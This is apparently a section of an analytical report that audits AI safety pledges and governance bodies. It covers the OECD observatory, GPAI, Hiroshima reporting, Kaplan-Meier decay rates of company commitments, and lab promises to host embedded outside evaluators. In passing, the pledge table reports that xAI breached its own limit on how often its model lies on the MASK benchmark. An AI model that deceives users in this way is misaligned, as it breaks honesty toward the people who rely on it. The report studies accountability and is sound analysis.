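- Countries outside the OECD kept their place, and the concept note gives them equal footing in decisions. Their fees come to about €160,000 a year, probably enough for one or two officials, and the partnership's budget still forms part of the one that the OECD adopts.
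- The research subjects have mostly dropped out of the list of projects, though individual experts may still work on them.

That is enough to code GPAI as absorbed, with no lapse, though an auditor who cared mainly about the research could reasonably code it as ended in July 2024. Judging the merger, unlike coding it, also depends on what would probably have happened without it. GPAI's hosting agreement was about to expire, so it might have lost its secretariat altogether.

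The merger also made GPAI harder to audit. Members' contributions used to go to a separate secretariat. Now most of the money is in the OECD's core budget, and the same secretariat serves GPAI, the policy database and the reporting framework. A cut to the OECD's AI programme would affect all three, so they are not independent cases.

### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, and the OECD launched a reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Organisations answer a long questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. The OECD dates every report, so this is one of the few AI initiatives where an auditor can count the organisations that reported again.

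| What was asked or pledged | By whom | Done by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To file a first report (February 2025) | 13 named companies | 13 |
| To update the report each year | 25 organisations that reported in 2025 | 16 |
| To file under version 2.0 (May 2026) | 56 organisations | 21 |

These counts include two unnamed American entries as Google's, because EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* lists Google among the organisations that reported in the first round and no other entry fits.

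Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists the 13 companies that promised to report. Twelve had reports online by 23 April 2025, about a week after the first-round deadline, and Amazon's appeared that October. All 13 kept their promise, whereas only 12 of 20 companies published safety frameworks after Seoul. But the reporting promise was much easier to keep, since a company only had to describe what it already did.

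Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 have not returned for the second round, although each first filed more than a year ago. In May, the OECD (2026) listed five of the nine (ABEJA, Amazon, KYP.ai, Preferred Networks and SoftBank) as pledging a new report, so they may only be late. If all five file, the share that dropped out after one report falls from 36% to 16%.

The OECD probably caused some of the delay. It published no reports between 29 December 2025 and 2 October 2026, then published 31 in one day. It had told organisations in March that it was revising the questionnaire, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026), and 16 of the 31 reports are labelled as second-quarter, so they may have waited for months. An auditor who looked in September would have seen no new reports for almost nine months and might have concluded that the scheme was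 fading.

The May pledges have no firm deadline, but organisations had to file by 1 September to be included in the OECD's next analysis. Thirty-five of the 56 organisations have no new report online, including Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI. Mistral also never published its Seoul framework.

The total of 60 reports overstates how much the scheme reveals about advanced AI, because it counts reports from OpenAI and from Fayston Preparatory School, a Korean school that has filed twice, equally. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all filed twice, but Meta and xAI have never filed. The OECD doesn't check what organisations write. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's analysis site, notes that the free-form answers can be hard to compare. A second report shows that a company is still willing to describe its practices, but a test would be stronger evidence that it follows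 the code.

### Audit entry

| | OECD observatory | UNESCO observatory | GPAI | Hiroshima reporting framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2020 | February 2024 | December 2018 as a plan, launched June 2020 | 7 February 2025 |
| Promised | A live database of AI policies, with research and data | Results of readiness assessments, expert contributions | International cooperation on responsible AI | Public reports on how organisations follow the G7 code, updated yearly |
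| Staff | OECD analysts and national contact points, number unknown | UNESCO's social sciences sector, number unknown | OECD secretariat, over 500 outside experts | OECD secretariat |
| Money | Part of the OECD's AI programme | Foundation support, sum unknown | OECD core budget, plus €20,000 from each member outside the OECD | No sum named |
| Outputs | Over 1,300 entries, some badly out of date | Readiness reports, the latest from mid-2026 | Centres' pilot projects, and OECD projects under its name | 60 reports from 44 organisations |
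| Status | Active | Assessments: active. Upkeep of the site and the 2024 additions: undetermined | Absorbed into another body | Active. First reports: delivered. Yearly updates: partly delivered |
| Lapse | None | None recorded | None, or July 2024 if the research subjects decide it | None for the framework |

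## Comparing the cases and estimating a decay rate

The OECD's Hiroshima reports are dated, so an auditor can count how many organizations reported again in a second year, but only for that scheme. To estimate how quickly AI safety promises lapse in general, an auditor has to put all the cases on one timeline.

### The cases side by side

In the table below, "funded" means someone has published a sum and at least part of it arrived. The last column gives the number of calendar months from the announcement to the lapse or, if there was no lapse, to December 2026.

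| Case | Announced | Promised | Staffed | Funded | Produced | Status | Lapse | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Jul 2023 | Eight safety practices | No | No | Company documents | Mostly undetermined | None | 41 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Jul 2023 | Shared research and practices | Yes | Yes | 18 briefs, five reports | Active | None | 41 |
| Superalignment team | Jul 2023 | To solve control of superintelligence in four years | Yes | Unclear | Published research | Ended | May 2024 | 10 |
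| Anthropic's policy | Sep 2023 | To pause if safeguards lag | Yes | Unclear | Nine versions | Weakened | Oct 2024 | 13 |
| AI Safety Fund | Oct 2023 | Over $10 million in grants | Yes | Yes | 23 grants | Active | None | 38 |
| American institute | Nov 2023 | Model tests and guides | Yes | Yes | Over 40 evaluations | Active | None | 37 |
| British institute | Nov 2023 | Model tests and research | Yes | Yes | Tests of over 30 models | Active | None | 37 |
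| OpenAI's framework | Dec 2023 | Safeguards at set risk levels | Yes | Unclear | One revision | Weakened | Apr 2025 | 16 |
| AI Elections Accord | Feb 2024 | Action on deceptive content in 2024 | No | No | Self-reports | Undetermined, expired | None | 10 |
| UNESCO observatory | Feb 2024 | Results of national assessments | Yes | Unclear | Country reports | Active, upkeep of site undetermined | None | 34 |
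| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Safety frameworks by Feb 2025 | No | No | 12 frameworks | Partly delivered | Feb 2025 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind's framework | May 2024 | To pause if safeguards lag | Unclear | Unclear | Revisions | Weakened | By Jun 2026 | 25 |
| International network | May 2024 | Joint tests and guidance | Members' staff | No | Three joint tests, one guide | Active, mission narrowed | None | 31 |
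| Hiroshima reporting | Feb 2025 | Yearly public reports | Yes | Unclear | 60 reports | Active | None | 22 |
| xAI's limit on lying | Aug 2025 | No model over 50% on MASK | Unclear | Unclear | One framework | Not delivered | Aug 2025 | 0 |
| OECD observatory | Feb 2020 | A live policy database | Yes | Unclear | Over 1,300 entries | Active | None | Left out |
| GPAI | Dec 2018 | Cooperation on responsible AI | Yes | Yes | Pilot projects | Absorbed | None | Left out |

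The calculation leaves out the last two rows because both bodies began before 2023. An audit of announcements since 2023 would miss an AI body that opened in 2020 and closed in 2021, so counting only the two that lasted would overstate survival. The calculation also excludes Current AI and the New Delhi commitments, which still need their own audits.

Some of the codes are simplifications. The Seoul commitments count as one case, although 11 of the 20 signatories delivered on time. The 25 months listed for Google DeepMind's pause commitment is a maximum, because nobody has established exactly when it ended. The Superalignment row covers only the team, because OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver the compute.

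### Building the survival curve

Medical researchers often have to estimate survival from patients who joined a study at different times, some of whom are still alive when it ends. The Kaplan-Meier method handles this, and it works the same way for pledges:

1. Sort the cases by how many months each one lasted.
2. At each lapse, count the cases still at risk, meaning those that had neither lapsed nor left the count before that month.
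3. Divide the number that survived that month by the number at risk.
4. Multiply the result by the running product from the earlier lapses.

A censored case leaves the group at risk after the last month in which anyone observed it. Because it doesn't count as a lapse, removing it does not change the survival estimate, but it leaves fewer cases at risk when later lapses occur. If a lapse occurs in that same month, the censored case still counts as at risk.

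| Month | Lapse | At risk | Survived | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | xAI breaches its MASK limit after a week | 15 | 14/15 | 0.933 |
| 9 | Nine Seoul signatories miss the deadline | 14 | 13/14 | 0.867 |
| 10 | OpenAI dissolves the Superalignment team | 13 | 12/13 | 0.800 |
| 13 | Anthropic loosens its safeguards clause | 11 | 10/11 | 0.727 |
| 16 | OpenAI loosens its framework | 10 | 9/10 | 0.655 |
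| 25 | Google DeepMind voids its pause commitment | 8 | 7/8 | 0.573 |

After month 10 the group at risk falls by two, because the Superalignment team has ended and the election accord has expired. The Hiroshima framework leaves the group at month 22 because it is only 22 months old. The curve stays at 57% from month 25 to month 41, when the observations end.

By a simple count, 9 of the 15 cases, or 60%, never lapsed. The two figures are close because few cases left the count early, but if half of the announcements had dated from 2026, the simple count would have greatly overstated how well they lasted.

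### From the curve to an annual rate

The constant-rate formula turns 57% survival after three years into an annual rate:

*h* = 1 − 0.573^(1/3) = 1 − 0.830 = 0.17

About 17% of the surviving cases lapse each year, and at that rate half would have lapsed after 3.7 years. Dividing the number of lapses by the total time under observation gives a similar figure. The 15 cases were observed for a total of 364 months, or 30.3 years, and six lapses over that time is 0.198 per year of observation. This converts to a yearly share of 18% (1 − *e*^−0.198).

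The yearly losses on the curve were 20%, 18% and 13%. The third-year figure reflects a single lapse, so it is weak evidence of a slowdown. Only five cases are more than three years old, which is too few to extend the curve to year five.

AI promises lapse at a rate of 17%, about as fast as the Johannesburg partnerships did on the stricter output test (16–18%), two or three times as fast as corporate emissions targets (5–9%), and nearly twenty times as fast as treaty bodies in their first ten years (0.9%). The comparison with emissions targets is unfair, though, because Jiang and colleagues counted a target as lost when a company missed it or stopped mentioning it, while half of the AI lapses are weakened texts. If only missed promises and closed bodies count, the AI rate drops to 7%, in the middle of the range for emissions targets.

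### How much the coding matters

| Version | Lapses | Alive after three years | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main coding | 6 of 15 | 57% | 17% |
| Weakened texts count as survivals | 3 of 15 | 80% | 7% |
| Renamed or narrowed bodies also count as lapses | 10 of 15 | 27% | 35% |
| Three doubtful or overlapping cases removed | 4 of 12 | 65% | 13% |
| Bodies only | 1 of 8 | 88% | 4% |
| Commitments and company frameworks only | 5 of 7 | 18% | 44% |

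The harsh version adds four lapses: the British institute in February 2025; the American one that June; the AI Safety Fund in mid-2025, when the companies' own Forum took it over; and the international network in December 2025. All four were still working in 2026, so 35% overestimates how often initiatives end. It is a more reasonable estimate of how often they stop matching exactly what their founders announced.

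By contrast, dating Anthropic's lapse to February 2026 instead of October 2024 only lowers three-year survival from 57.3% to 56.6%. An auditor with limited time should therefore work on the labels before the dates.

The last two rows are the most informative. One of the eight bodies ended, while five of the seven commitments lapsed, so the pooled 17% describes neither group. That figure depends largely on the mix of cases, and adding ten more institutes would lower it even if companies kept their pledges no better than before. The rate for the relevant kind of promise is a better starting estimate, at about 4% a year for a body that has opened and about 44% a year for a company's written pledge.

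Even the 44% may be too low. The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that a censored case would lapse at the same rate as the cases still in the count. The White House commitments are the only case in the table to survive beyond 25 months, and they count as alive largely because outsiders can't see whether companies still keep them.

Chance adds more uncertainty. In the 12-case version, four cases (33%) lapsed, but the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 10% to 65%. For the full curve, the 95% interval runs from 28% to 78% still active after three years, or a decay rate of 8% to 34% a year. The 12-case version drops Google DeepMind's framework, whose lapse has no exact date; xAI's, which overlaps with the Seoul case; and the Frontier Model Forum, which runs the fund.

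Those intervals also assume that the cases are independent, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is wider. OpenAI accounts for two of the six lapses. The American government ran one institute, helped to found the network and collected the White House pledges.

### Famous cases and forgotten announcements

The table contains well-known cases, which could bias the estimated decay rate in either direction. Journalists write about dramatic closures like that of the Superalignment team, which makes lapses easier to find. But well-known initiatives also tend to have rich or powerful backers, which may help them last, and announcements that nobody followed up probably never reached the table. The bias toward a low rate seems larger, since the press overlooked nearly all failures and disappearances of corporate emissions targets.

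If the table is missing five announcements that all came to nothing within six months, adding them lowers three-year survival from 57% to 43% and raises the annual decay rate from 17% to about 25%. Five is a guess, but a modest one, given that governments and companies held four AI summits in those three years.

An auditor could avoid this problem by fixing the list of promises before anyone knows the results, for example by copying every promise from one summit's documents and following them all, even the dull ones. The Seoul signatories already form such a group, since it includes everyone who signed. Of the 20, nine missed the deadline in whole or in part. By June 2026, four of the others (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had weakened or voided a pledge to pause. That leaves at most seven of 20 (35%) with a clean record two years after the summit. This figure combines two different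 promises, to publish a framework and to pause, but it is still well below the 57% on the main curve.

Some promises can't be listed because their text isn't public. ARI (2026) wrote to President Trump on 9 September asking the government to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Until the government does, an auditor can record only that the framework exists.

### What separates the cases that lasted

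The obvious candidates are a deadline, a budget, an outside tracker, a law, and dependence on one sponsor. The main coding gives these counts:

| Feature | Lapsed, with the feature | Lapsed, without it |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline or numerical limit | 3 of 5 | 3 of 10 |
| Published money that arrived | 0 of 4 | 6 of 11 |
| A regular outside tracker or scorecard | 5 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
| A law that now covers the same ground | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |
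| One leader or administration as sponsor | 1 of 3 | 5 of 12 |

Cases with a law or a tracker survived less often in the table, but that doesn't show that laws or trackers caused the lapses. The law row contains the four company frameworks, and at least three of them had lapsed before California's law took effect in January 2026. Watchdogs follow written commitments, and hardly anyone scores institutes. The seven cases with a tracker are exactly the seven commitments, so these data can't show whether tracking affects survival or merely reveals lapses. Rapson and Kirton's results for dated G7 and G20 promises raise the same doubt about deadlines.

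Money is the most plausible factor in whether an initiative lasted. None of the four cases with a published sum lapsed. If the six lapses had fallen at random among the 15 cases, all four would have escaped about 9% of the time, so this could be luck. But money plausibly helps because closing a funded organisation means dismissing people and returning or reallocating money, which somebody has to decide and defend, whereas a company can rewrite a policy quickly. All four cases are also organisations, so we can't tell from these cases whether having money or being an organisation made the difference.

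The effect of a single sponsor is harder to code. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the Trump administration spent its first year "systematically dismantling" the AI safety efforts it inherited from Biden. The American institute kept its $10 million a year but lost influence with the change of sponsor. Axios also reported that it had no role in the president's AI order of June 2026 and that the Commerce Department would not discuss why. At OpenAI, the Superalignment team lost its compute and was then disbanded after Sutskever fell out with Altman. Losing a patron seems more dangerous for a team inside a company than for an agency with its own budget line, but two cases are too few to establish this.

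None of these five comparisons can support a firm claim. Apart from those that are an accident of timing, the most lopsided is the one for trackers. A split that uneven would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time, and testing five features makes finding one up to five times as likely. An auditor would need roughly 40 cases in each group to reliably tell a 20% lapse rate from a 50% one.

### The September 2026 promise of outside evaluators

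The method is most useful on a promise that is still young, since an auditor can fix the indicators before anyone knows the result. On 12 September 2026, days after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had set off public alarm about AI, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host outside safety evaluators. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, reports that they would have desks, access badges and the right to publish key findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI the same day. Other leaders said less:

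| Company | Who spoke | What he said | How to code it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | It will host evaluators with "employee-like access" and let them publish | Commitment, no date |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Independent evaluators will have "employee-like access" | Commitment, no date |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | He supports Amodei's plan, and rivals should test each other's models | Support |
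| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | A standards body should review models, and labs should embed evaluators | Call for action, wording to check |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella | Labs should embed evaluators | Call for action, wording to check |

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) is the source for Musk's idea of mutual testing. The entries for Hassabis and Nadella rest partly on an open letter that cites their posts. An auditor should save those posts and check them for words such as "we will", because a call for others to act does not commit the speaker to anything. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), in July Amodei wanted a federal agency able to block releases, Hassabis an industry-funded standards body and Altman an international forum. An audit could not mark any of the three as late on these proposals.

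The open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026) also sets five conditions that can serve as indicators: independence, variety, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access. It came out on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Each condition combines several demands, so it helps to split them into separate indicators. OpenAI's pilot, announced on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, is a first case to test them on.

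| Indicator | Evidence from the OpenAI pilot | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Are the evaluators free of other significant business with the company, and of pay that depends on findings? | Transluce takes no payment. Goodfire's position is less clear | Undetermined |
| Do several organisations cover different risks? | Four organisations with different tasks | Yes |
| Do the evaluators publish their terms? | Transluce and Apollo did | Yes |
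| Can they go straight to a board committee? | Transluce can | Yes |
| Are redactions temporary and limited to a few protected interests? | OpenAI may ask Transluce to cut any non-public information | No |
| Are they protected from lawsuits and loss of funding? | No published protection in Transluce's terms | Undetermined |
| Do they have the access of senior safety staff? | Transluce says its access is not comparable | No |

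Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually useful to an auditor because it lists both what the nonprofit could get and what it couldn't. Its staff have six weeks on site from early December, with raw reasoning traces from a handful of models, and OpenAI decides on any request for more. They can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the unredacted report. This is a serious gap because on-site evaluators are most valuable for models the public can't test.

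Goodfire's row is undetermined for another reason. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined the offer, which counts in favour of its independence.

Critics focus on access to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)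 describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.

An auditor also needs a baseline, or the companies will get credit for what they already did. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked through a remote connection under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Under the November terms, OpenAI can ask for cuts, but Transluce keeps editorial control over the rest and can tell readers if the cuts affected its conclusions. The pilot therefore improves on the June terms. It still falls short of what Altman promised, but he named no date, so the shortfall isn't a lapse.

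### Check dates

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. This accord does have deadlines, but only since 3 December, when the White House published them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

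| Check date | What to check | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Internal safety team formed, outside auditor hired, roadmap for technical controls announced | Six accord signatories |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards in place, and a board committee meeting held to review compliance | Six accord signatories |
| 31 March 2027 | Reports from Transluce and Apollo published, and the broader Transluce assessment planned for early 2027 under way | OpenAI |
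| 31 March 2027 | Evaluators named, on site and free to publish | Anthropic |
| 12 September 2027 | All seven indicators, one year after the promise | Anthropic and OpenAI, plus any company whose original post contains a firm promise |

The accord and the September promise need separate rows in the audit, because a company can meet the accord by hiring an accounting firm by 31 December, without giving anyone a desk. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its pilot as a way of meeting the accord, and he suspects that the company is walking back Altman's stronger words. The auditor can decide now how to classify the September promise. If OpenAI says that the pilot is all it intends to offer, the promise counts as weakened from that day. If OpenAI says nothing and access is no wider by 12 September 2027, the promise counts as partly delivered.

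Two of the accord's items will be hard to score. The companies promised to hire an auditor but did not promise to name one, so a company that says nothing will be scored "undetermined" on 1 January. They only "aim" to hold the committee meeting by the end of January, so a company that tries and fails has still kept its word.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. None of the companies promised that, so it belongs in a separate column as a measure of quality. The same goes for what companies do with the findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as requiring companies to fix the problems testers find.

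At the 44% rate for written commitments, an auditor should expect about one of the two firm promises, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, to be broken or weakened by September 2027. Ough is optimistic partly because hosting evaluators might discourage legislation. If so, the promises may last only as long as the threat of legislation. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a House proposal that would make embedded evaluators compulsory and, if passed, replace both promises with a legal duty.

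### What software can do, and what needs a person

Ordinary software can do the routine part of this work by saving a dated copy of each policy page every day, flagging changes in wording, and sending a reminder on each check date. That alone would have caught Anthropic's deletion of the White House commitments and the Commerce Department's removal of its page on testing agreements.

Language models can do more of the reading. They can match the clauses of two versions of a policy that has no redline, search for evidence in Korean or French, and draft a verdict with a quotation for each indicator. The drafts need checking, because the AI judges in the international network's third joint test were often too lenient, and a lenient coder would miss lapses. Using a company's own model to score that company's promises is also a conflict of interest, so an auditor should run the same task on models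 from at least two developers and review every disagreement.

With so few cases, a person should review every one that could be relabeled as lapsed. Relabeling the British institute alone raises the annual rate from 17% to 21%. A person also has to make the judgments that affect the rate, such as whether an absorbed body's work continues, whether changing "will" to "may" in a clause cancels the pledge, and whether a page with a new date has new content. Someone has to write to the company or ministry as well, because there may be no online record of a budget that arrived or a team that quietly dispersed.
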